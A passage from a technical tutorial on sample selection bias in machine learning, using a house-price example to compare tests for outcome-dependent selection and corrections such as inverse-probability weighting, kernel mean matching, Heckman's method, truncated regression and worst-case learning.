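For the fitted line, $\sigma = 0.78$ and the formula gives about 14 houses. In a milder case, where houses above the median price are a third as likely to enter the records as cheaper ones, the flexible learner's predictions are too low by 0.21 on average and the formula gives about 90 houses. Detecting an average error of a tenth of $\sigma$ would take 800 houses. The calculation treats the model as fixed, which is reasonable when the selected sample is much larger than the reference sample.

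An average residual different from zero shows that the model is wrong for the population, but the cause may be selection on features. The straight line fitted to the lower half of the parabola $y = x^2$ has an average residual of 0.125 on the population, although selection there depended on $x$ alone. The developer can separate the causes by comparing reference cases with selected cases that have similar features. In the parabola, outcomes at any $x$ below 0.5 are the same in both samples. In the example population, the mean price of average-sized houses is 0 in the reference sample and −0.56 in the records. A regression on both samples together, with a flexible function of the features and an indicator for the reference cases, formally tests for a difference in outcomes at the same features.

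If the developer knows which houses are missing from the records, drawing only from those is more efficient, because the line's average residual on them is 1.17, twice as large as on random houses. Either way, the developer must get the outcome for nearly every case drawn. If the owners of expensive houses refuse to say what they paid, the reference sample has the same selection as the records, and agreement between the two doesn't show that the records are free of it.

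### Why no test on the observed data can settle the matter

Apart from the reference sample, every method so far has needed an assumption about the population or about how selection works. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that this is unavoidable. For any model in which selection depends on unobserved outcomes, there is another in which it does not, and the two fit the observed data equally well.

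The construction is short. Suppose the developer has the features of all cases and the outcomes of the selected ones. Any model of this situation splits into four parts:

$$\underbrace{p(x, S = 1)\; p(y \mid x, S = 1)}_{\text{selected cases}} \qquad \underbrace{p(x, S = 0)\; p(y \mid x, S = 0)}_{\text{unselected cases}}$$

The data constrain only the first three parts. The last, the distribution of outcomes for unselected cases given their features, comes entirely from the model's assumptions. We can therefore take a model with outcome-dependent selection, keep the first three parts and replace the last with $p(y \mid x, S = 1)$. Selected and unselected cases with the same features then have the same distribution of outcomes, so selection depends only on features, and the probability of the observed data is unchanged.

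In the example population, this gives two accounts of the same records.

| | Price ceiling | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a house of size $x$ enters the records | 1 below the median price, 0 above it | $\Phi(-x)$, whatever its price |
| Average price at size 2 | 1.41 | −0.26 |
| Average price of the missing houses | 0.80 | −0.48 |
| Average price in the town | 0 | −0.64 |
| Population risk of the flexible learner | 1.10 | 0.20 |

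In the counterpart, no house in the town sells for more than 0 and the flexible learner is exactly right. Both accounts produce the same edge in the histogram, the same narrowing of the residuals and the same result from Heckman's test, −0.707, even though the counterpart contains no selection on the outcome. A developer may well find such a town absurd, but only because they know something about house prices.

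According to *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026), any quantity computed from the observed data has the same distribution under a model and its counterpart, at every sample size, so no statistic can distinguish them. A test can still reject a particular model. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives examples with two yes-or-no variables, either of which may be missing, where the model has seven free parameters. An unrestricted description of the observed data needs more, so the data can contradict the model. But rejecting one account of selection on features does not reject them all, because any model that fits has a counterpart that fits equally well and in which selection depends on features.

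#### The Slovenian plebiscite

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey that the Slovenian government ran a month before the 1990 vote on independence from Yugoslavia. It asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote, and many answered "don't know". Since staying at home counted as a no, the quantity of interest was the share who would both attend and vote yes. That share is 69.4% if every "don't know" is counted as a no and 90.4% if every one is counted as a yes.

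Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of them fit the observed answers perfectly, so we cannot choose between them by fit, although their predictions for the people who had not answered differed sharply. All four had the same missing-at-random counterpart, which gave an estimate of 89.2%. The actual result was 88.5%.

Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for starting from the assumption that answers are missing at random. However, the evidence comes from one survey, and opinions may have changed during the month. The vote, not the survey, also showed which estimates were close. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) concludes that where no such check exists, analysts should vary the untestable assumptions and see how much the answer changes, which is called sensitivity analysis.

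#### How outside information gets round the theorem

The theorem holds for a fixed set of observed data, and outside information adds to that set. Outcomes for a random reference sample show $p(y \mid x)$ in the whole population. Together with the records and the selection probability at each $x$, this determines $p(y \mid x, S = 0)$ wherever some cases are missing, so the modeller can no longer choose that distribution freely. Kawano and colleagues cite the theorem to argue that evaluators of AI systems should grade a random sample of outputs, since the grades alone cannot validate an assumption about which outputs were graded.

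Even a single published number can help. If the tax office reports that the average price in the town is 0, the counterpart, which implies −0.64, is false. A matching average would be weaker evidence, because errors at different sizes can cancel. It also helps to know how the records were produced. A developer who learns that the agency deletes every sale above a fixed price knows, without a test, that selection depends on price.

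## What weighting and selection models can repair

A developer cannot determine from the records alone how selection worked, so correcting for it requires an assumption. Different corrections make different assumptions, and each can make predictions worse if its assumption is false.

### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

Suppose selection depends only on the features and the developer knows the selection probability of every training case. The developer gives each case the importance weight

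$$w(x) = \frac{P(S = 1)}{P(S = 1 \mid x)}$$

and picks the model with the lowest weighted average loss. This average estimates the population risk for the same reason that weighted validation does. Written with selection probabilities, the argument is:

$$\mathbb{E}[w(x)\,L \mid S = 1] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S\,L}{P(S = 1 \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P(S = 1 \mid x)\;\mathbb{E}[L \mid x]}{P(S = 1 \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}[L]$$

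The first step uses $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid S = 1] = \mathbb{E}[S\,\cdot\,]/P(S = 1)$. The second step averages over cases with the same features, for which selection is unrelated to the loss. In the two-district example, weighted ERM limited to one price for the whole town picks 400 thousand, the best single price, instead of 240 thousand.

The second step fails if selection depends on the outcome. The same proof works if $P(S = 1 \mid x, y)$ replaces $P(S = 1 \mid x)$, and *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) states the result in this general form. But the developer then has to know how selection depends on the outcome, and cannot learn this from the features of population cases.

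The calculation also divides by the selection probability, so that probability must be above zero everywhere. If selection leaves a region empty, the weighted average converges to $\mathbb{E}[L]$ minus that region's contribution, and a model can do arbitrarily badly there without raising that average.

Finally, the developer must know the selection probabilities, though only up to a constant factor. $P(S = 1)$ multiplies every model's loss equally, so it does not affect which model has the lowest loss. It does matter when there is a penalty on complexity, because it changes the balance between the loss and the penalty.

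Even correct weights matter mainly when the model is too simple for the data, and unweighted kernel regression often does as well.

### Estimated weights

In practice the developer usually has to estimate the weights from a reference sample of features. When the cases fall into a few kinds, counting how many there are of each is enough. If a random sample of 100 houses from the two districts happens to include 55 eastern ones instead of 50, the eastern weight rises from 5 to 5.5 and the other falls from 0.56 to 0.5. The single predicted price then rises from 400 to 420 thousand, and this ordinary sampling error increases the loss by only 1%, from 40,000 to 40,400.

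With many features, a developer can estimate importance weights using a classifier that separates sample from population. If the classifier gives a case probability $c$ of coming from the population, the case's weight is $c/(1 - c)$. Sahoo and colleagues used this method to adjust an online health survey to a telephone survey. Small errors in $c$ can greatly change the weights of the cases that are rarest in the sample, since a probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 19 and a probability of 0.97 gives a weight of about 32.

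#### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching skips the selection probabilities and looks directly for weights that make the sample resemble the population. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the list of quantities that a kernel implicitly compares, so that $K(x, x') = \Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(x')$. For $n$ training cases $x_i$ and $m$ reference cases $x'_j$, the method solves

$$\min_{w}\; \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\Phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Phi(x'_j) \right\rVert \quad \text{with } 0 \leq w_i \leq B \text{ and } \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i - 1\right| \leq \epsilon$$

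The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy of the two-sample test, with weights on the training cases. If the kernel equals 1 for houses in the same district and 0 otherwise, the two averages are the district shares. Matching them requires $0.9\,w_{\text{west}} = 0.5$ and $0.1\,w_{\text{east}} = 0.5$, which gives the correct weights of 5/9 and 5. For a kernel as rich as the Gaussian, the average of $\Phi$ determines the whole distribution, so the method finds the correct weights with unlimited data and a high enough cap $B$.

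#### What errors in the weights cost

Cortes and colleagues bound how far wrong weights can move the population risk. Take a method such as kernel ridge regression, with a kernel whose scores never exceed 1, a penalty $\lambda$, and a loss that changes by at most $\ell$ per unit change in the prediction. If $f_w$ and $f_{\hat w}$ are the models fitted with the true and the estimated weights, each scaled to sum to about 1, then

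$$|R(f_w) - R(f_{\hat w})| \leq \frac{\ell^2}{2\lambda}\sum_i |w_i - \hat w_i|$$

A lighter penalty therefore makes the model more sensitive to wrong weights. If the developer estimates the weights by counting, the bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, where $n_0$ is the number of population cases of the rarest kind that appears in the training data. The bound also grows with the square of the largest inverse selection probability. So the size of the reference sample matters less than the number of rare cases in it.

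The bound for kernel mean matching contains the square root of the kernel matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Two training cases a tenth of a bandwidth apart are enough to raise this ratio to 200. In a dense sample the bound is therefore too loose to guarantee a small error, although the method may still work.

Cortes and colleagues also tested both methods on nine regression datasets. They made selection depend smoothly on a random combination of the features and trained support vector regression on the selected cases. To estimate the weights by counting, they grouped similar cases with a decision tree and compared the numbers of selected and available cases in each leaf. The table gives the error as a share of the outcome's variance for four of the datasets.

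| Dataset | No weights | True weights | Counting in tree leaves | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.595 |
| Boston housing | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.482 | 0.469 |
| Bank32nh | 0.903 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.691 |
| Puma8nh | 0.685 | 0.674 | 0.641 | 0.903 |

Weights estimated by counting beat unweighted training on all nine datasets, though sometimes by little. Kernel mean matching did worse than no weights on four, and on California housing its error was 50% higher. This is a poor result for a test that favoured weighting. The experimenters tried ten random combinations of features and kept the one for which the true weights helped most. Tuning may be part of the problem. Cortes and colleagues knew of no principled way to cross-validate kernel mean matching, because it produces weights only for the cases it is given.

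### Several samples with known selection rules

Developers who have more than one sample and know how each was selected can combine them with Vardi's method, which Laforgue and Clémençon build into ERM. Let sample $k$ contain $n_k$ cases, and let its selection rule $\omega_k(z)$ be the relative chance that a case $z = (x, y)$ enters the sample. For a random sample, $\omega_k = 1$ everywhere. For a sample of houses under a price ceiling, $\omega_k$ is 1 below the ceiling and 0 above it.

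Write $\Omega_k$ for the average of $\omega_k$ over the population. In the pooled data, cases like $z$ are over-represented in proportion to $\sum_k n_k\,\omega_k(z)/\Omega_k$, so the correct weight is the inverse of this sum:

$$\pi_i = \left(\sum_{k} \frac{n_k\,\omega_k(z_i)}{\Omega_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The averages $\Omega_k$ are unknown because they refer to the population. But the weighted sample is supposed to match the population, so averaging $\omega_k$ over it must give $\Omega_k$ back. That provides one equation for each sample:

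$$\Omega_k = \sum_i \pi_i\,\omega_k(z_i)$$

In general, a computer has to solve these equations together by minimising a convex function. For the Boston experiment, with 250 cheap houses and 50 random ones, they can be solved by hand.

Suppose 31 of the 50 random houses are below the price ceiling and 19 above it. The pooled sample then has 281 houses below and 19 above. The random sample has $\Omega_2 = 1$, and $\Omega_1$ is the unknown share of the population below the ceiling. The weights are

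$$\pi_{\text{below}} = \frac{1}{250/\Omega_1 + 50} \qquad \pi_{\text{above}} = \frac{1}{50}$$

and the equation for the random sample requires all the weights to sum to 1:

$$\frac{281}{250/\Omega_1 + 50} + \frac{19}{50} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Omega_1 = \frac{31}{50} = 0.62$$

So $\Omega_1$ is the share of random houses below the ceiling. Each house below the ceiling gets a weight of $1/453$ and each house above it a weight of $1/50$, so a house above the ceiling counts about nine times as much as one below. By the usual formula, the 300 weighted houses have an effective sample size of about 112. In the example population, with a ceiling at the same percentile and unlimited data, weighted ERM recovers the true slope of 0.71, while unweighted ERM on the pooled data gives 0.52.

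The 50 random houses supply the missing region because their selection rule gives every house a positive chance of being drawn. Without them, the sum in the weight formula would be zero for an expensive house, and there would be no expensive house to weight. The random houses also show the relative sizes of the two regions. If the developer had 250 houses from below the ceiling and 50 from above it, but no random sample, the equations would hold for any $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$, because the same data could come from a town of mostly cheap houses or one of mostly expensive houses.

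Overlapping samples can determine the proportions without a random sample of the whole population. Suppose one sample covers a town's houses below 30 thousand dollars, 60% of them below 20, and another covers those above 20, half of them below 30. The band from 20 to 30 is then two thirds as large as the band below it and as large as the band above it, so the three bands hold 43%, 29% and 29% of the town's houses. Laforgue and Clémençon require the samples to be linked by overlaps like this one and together to cover the whole population.

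Under these conditions, the weighted method provably learns at the same rate as ERM on the same number of random cases. The theorem assumes that every sample keeps at least a fixed share of the pooled data as the pool grows. Adding a million cheap houses to the 50 random ones would violate this assumption, and the developer would still have only about 19 expensive houses to learn from. A random sample can also be too small to contain any expensive houses. Five random houses would all fall below the ceiling 9% of the time.

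### A cause of selection that only the training data record

Often the developer knows what drove selection but cannot use it in the model. *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information* (Boeken, de Kroon et al., 2023) gives the example of a lender that decides partly on costly expert advice. The lender wants a new model that works without the advice, but leaving it out of $x$ makes selection depend on the outcome.

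Suppose selection depends only on $x$ and the extra variable $z$. The developer needs $z$ for the training cases and for a reference sample, but not for future cases. Boeken and colleagues' repeated regression first trains a model on the selected cases to predict the outcome from $x$ and $z$. It then applies this model to the reference cases and trains a second model to predict the first model's predictions from $x$ alone.

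Suppose the doctors decide whom to treat partly on a frailty score, and half of the patients with the same recorded features are frail. If the treatment has side effects in 40% of frail patients and 10% of the others, the true rate among these patients is 25%. If the doctors treat 10% of the frail patients and 50% of the others, only a sixth of the treated patients are frail and the recorded rate is 15%. Repeated regression averages 40% and 10% over the true mix, which gives 25%. Weighting each treated patient by the inverse of their probability of treatment, 0.1 or 0.5, also gives 25%.

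The methods differ if the doctors treat no very frail patients. There are then no such patients to weight, but repeated regression can still extend the relation between frailty and side effects beyond the treated patients. Boeken and colleagues found that repeated regression could have a considerable advantage in regions without training data. The advantage depends on the first model having the right form for very frail patients.

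### Heckman's correction

The two steps that test for selection on unrecorded influences also correct for it. After adding $\lambda(w)$ to the regression, the developer drops the term $c\,\lambda$ when predicting for a random member of the population. For a case known to be missing from the sample, the average noise is not zero but

$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid x, S = 0] = -c\,\frac{\varphi(w)}{1 - \Phi(w)}$$

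In the example population, where the records hold only houses below the median price, this adds 0.56 to the predicted price of an average-sized house that is missing from the records.

The corrected slope is imprecise because $\lambda$ is almost linear in size. With 1,000 recorded houses and the sizes of the unrecorded ones, a rough calculation gives the slope a standard error of about 0.08, compared with 0.02 in a random sample of 1,000. The expected population risk is about 0.52, compared with 0.95 for the uncorrected line. This assumes that the noise is normal and the true relation is straight. As with the test, a slight bend in the relation can be mistaken for selection, and the correction then makes a good line worse.

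#### Corrections for flexible models

Brewer and Carlson extend Heckman's idea to machine learning with a control function, a term that accounts for the unusual noise in the selected cases. *Nonseparable Sample Selection Models with Censored Selection Rules* (2018) explains that, among the selected cases, the noise no longer depends on the features once the analyst holds the control function fixed. In Heckman's model, $\lambda$ is the control function.

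Brewer and Carlson remove the effect of selection before training. A simple way is to subtract the estimated $c\,\lambda$ from each recorded outcome and train any learner on the result. In the example population, recorded houses of size 2 have an average price of −0.26 and a $\lambda$ of 2.37. Subtracting $-0.707 \times 2.37$ raises the average to 1.41, the true value. A forest trained on the adjusted prices can therefore predict far above the ceiling, which no forest trained on the raw prices can do.

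The hard part is estimating $c$. A flexible learner can fit any function of size, including $\lambda$, so the developer cannot tell from the records how much of the fitted curve is due to selection. Separating the two requires either a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, or a formula for the true relation. Under a strict price ceiling no such variable exists, so even a flexible model needs the formula.

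Ordinary weighting often made the bias worse in their simulations, probably because the largest weights go to the records with the largest $\lambda$.

O'Neill (2025), in *Type 2 Tobit Sample Selection Models with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, notes that Brewer and Carlson's method relies on jointly normal noise and has no way to measure its uncertainty. O'Neill's model uses a sum of trees in both the selection and outcome equations, and replaces the single normal distribution for the noise with a flexible mixture of normals. It estimates both equations together and gives a range of plausible values for the link between their noise terms. Using trees relaxes the linearity assumption, but it makes a variable that affects only selection even more valuable.

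#### Truncated regression

Heckman's method needs the features of unselected cases. If the developer has only the records, but knows that they stop at a price $t$, truncated regression is an alternative. It suits data like those from the US income experiments that enrolled only families below a set income. The method assumes normal noise and maximises the probability of the recorded prices, given that each had to be below the ceiling:

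$$p(y \mid x,\, y < t) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y - \alpha - \beta x}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{t - \alpha - \beta x}{\sigma}\right)}$$

Least squares maximises only the numerator, which pulls the line down towards the recorded prices of large houses. A higher line makes those prices less likely, but it also makes the denominator smaller, because fewer large houses would fall under the ceiling. With enough records, the two effects balance at the true line.

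On 1,000 records from the example population, truncated regression estimates the slope with a standard error of about 0.05, and its expected population risk is about 0.51. It is more precise than the two-step method, although it uses less data, because it also assumes an exact ceiling on the price. The counterpart town, where no house sells above 0, would produce identical records. Truncated regression would still predict 1.41 for a house of size 2 there, although the true average is −0.26.

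### Debiased estimates of an average

Recent econometric work mostly targets an average, such as the mean price in the town or the effect of a treatment, instead of a prediction rule. It combines a model of the outcomes, $\mu(x)$, with inverse-probability weights:

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(x) + \frac{S\,\big(y - \mu(x)\big)}{P(S = 1 \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose $\mu$ is the bad model that predicts 240 thousand everywhere. The second term then averages −40 in the west and 360 in the east, or 160 over the town, so the estimate is 240 + 160 = 400, which is correct. If $\mu$ is right, the residuals average zero, so wrong probabilities do not bias the estimate. The bias is the average product of the two models' errors, so it is small if either model is good.

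*Double machine learning for sample selection models* (Bia, Huber and Lafférs, 2020) uses this idea to estimate a treatment effect when some outcomes are missing, and fits the component models with machine learning. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (2025) extends the method to several selection rules at once, such as when a wage is recorded only if a person has a job and answers the survey.

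Weighted estimates become unstable when they divide by an estimated probability near zero. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a random forest to learn the weights directly. In the paper's simulations, the usual approach was highly sensitive to its tuning settings and the forest was more stable.

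They also bound the bias that remains if selection depends on unrecorded factors. The bound is $\tilde S \times C_Y \times C_S$. The data determine $\tilde S$, which is the typical residual times the typical weight, but the analyst has to guess $C_Y$ and $C_S$. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in outcomes that the unrecorded factors would explain, and $C_S^2$ is how much they would change the weights, relative to the weights' average square.

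Suppose a study compares the log wages of two groups of equal size, half of the wages in each group are missing, and residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4. Then $\tilde S = 0.4 \times \sqrt{8} = 1.13$. If the unrecorded factors account for 5% in both places, the bias is at most $1.13 \times 0.05 = 0.057$, or about 6% of wages. Applied to US census survey data, the method gave a larger gender wage gap than a standard estimate that ignored selection. Bjelac and colleagues judge that only implausibly strong unrecorded factors would overturn this result.

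### Worst-case learning when nobody knows the rule

A developer who cannot model the selection may still be willing to limit its strength. Sahoo and colleagues assume that the outcome changes a case's chance of selection by at most a factor $\Gamma$ once the features are known:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \leq \frac{P(S = 1 \mid x, y)}{P(S = 1 \mid x)} \leq \Gamma$$

When $\Gamma = 1$, selection depends only on the features. If houses above the median price are a third as likely to enter the records as cheaper ones, $\Gamma = 3$ is large enough for houses of every size. The features themselves may affect selection to almost any degree.

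Many populations could have produced the same sample under this limit, and the method chooses the model whose risk is lowest in the worst of them. For a numerical outcome, the worst population at each $x$ counts the cases with the highest losses $\Gamma$ times and the rest $1/\Gamma$ times. The high-loss group makes up a share $1/(\Gamma + 1)$ of the cases, which keeps the total at 1. Sahoo and colleagues show that ordinary ERM can find this model if it uses the loss

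$$\frac{L}{\Gamma} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)a(x) + \left(\Gamma - \frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)\max\big(L - a(x),\, 0\big)$$

The developer trains $f$ and the extra function $a$ together on the selected sample. The best $a(x)$ is the loss threshold that separates the high-loss cases at $x$ from the others.

Their illustration has one yes-or-no feature. When it is 1 the outcome is either 10 or −10, and when it is 0 the outcome is either 4 or −4. In both groups two thirds of the sampled outcomes are positive, so ERM with squared error predicts a third of the typical size, 3.33 and 1.33. But the negative outcomes could make up as much as $\Gamma/3$ of the population. The worst-case prediction for the first group is therefore

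$$10 \times \left(1 - \frac{2\Gamma}{3}\right)$$

until it reaches zero at $\Gamma = 1.5$. The table gives the average squared error in this group for different true shares of positive outcomes.

| Prediction | Two thirds positive (no bias) | 58% positive | Half positive | 78% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 (ERM) | 88.9 | 100.0 | 111.1 | 74.1 |
| 1.67 ($\Gamma = 1.25$) | 91.7 | 97.2 | 102.8 | 84.3 |
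| 0 ($\Gamma = 1.5$) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

If there was no bias, full caution raises the error by an eighth. The largest loss comes when selection worked in the opposite direction and under-represented positive outcomes. The method protects against the worst-case population, which may be unlikely.

A simpler version of the method limits the combined effect of features and outcome with a single factor. In the illustration, it lowers the prediction for the first group and never changes the prediction for the second, because the worst-case population contains more of the group with large errors. For some values of $\Gamma$, the prediction for the first group falls below that for the second. Guarding against a change in the mix of groups helps little here, because the model has each case's group as an input.

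Another experiment used 2021 data from the online health survey, which had a response rate of 2–10%, to train models that predict a score for anxiety and depression from 44 features. It then tested them on a telephone survey with a 44% response rate. As $\Gamma$ rose, the loss on the online survey rose, while the loss on the telephone survey fell at first and then rose too. Weighting the cases to match the telephone survey's mix of people further improved a linear model, but flexible neural networks did about as well without the weights. The online survey alone could not have shown which $\Gamma$ was best, so the developer needs outside knowledge or a few population outcomes to choose it.

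### Houses of a kind never sampled

We test each method on two incomplete sets of records from the example population. One leaves out every house larger than average, and the other leaves out every house above the median price.

| Method | No houses larger than average | No houses above the median price |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weights based on size | All recorded houses get the same weight, so the fit does not change | Raises the line's risk from 0.95 to 1.09 |
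| Kernel mean matching | Moves much of the weight to houses of nearly average size | Favours large houses with unusually low prices |
| Vardi's weights with a random sample | Random large houses count for more | Random expensive houses count for more |
| Heckman's two steps | No useful correction; the line continues past the edge | Recovers the line if its assumptions hold |
| Control function with a forest | Predicts about 0 for every larger house | Can predict above the ceiling if $c$ is right |
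| Truncated regression with the known price ceiling, if any | The line continues past the edge | Recovers the line if the noise is normal |
| Debiased average | Has no estimate for the larger half | Gives an average price of −0.64 instead of 0 |
| Worst-case learning | No guarantee for larger houses | No finite $\Gamma$ allows a strict ceiling |

Kernel mean matching can do harm in the first case. No weights can make a sample of small houses match the whole town, so the method gets as close as it can by putting more weight on the largest houses in the sample, up to the cap $B$. A few records then dominate the fit, even though equal weights would have worked as well as any others.

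Only Vardi's method uses outcomes from the missing region, and even a few such outcomes can test the methods that extrapolate. With 20 houses drawn at random from the larger half, the average residual of a fitted line has a standard error of about 0.16. The developer would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.45 in the line. A forest that predicts 0 for those houses has a larger average error, 0.56.
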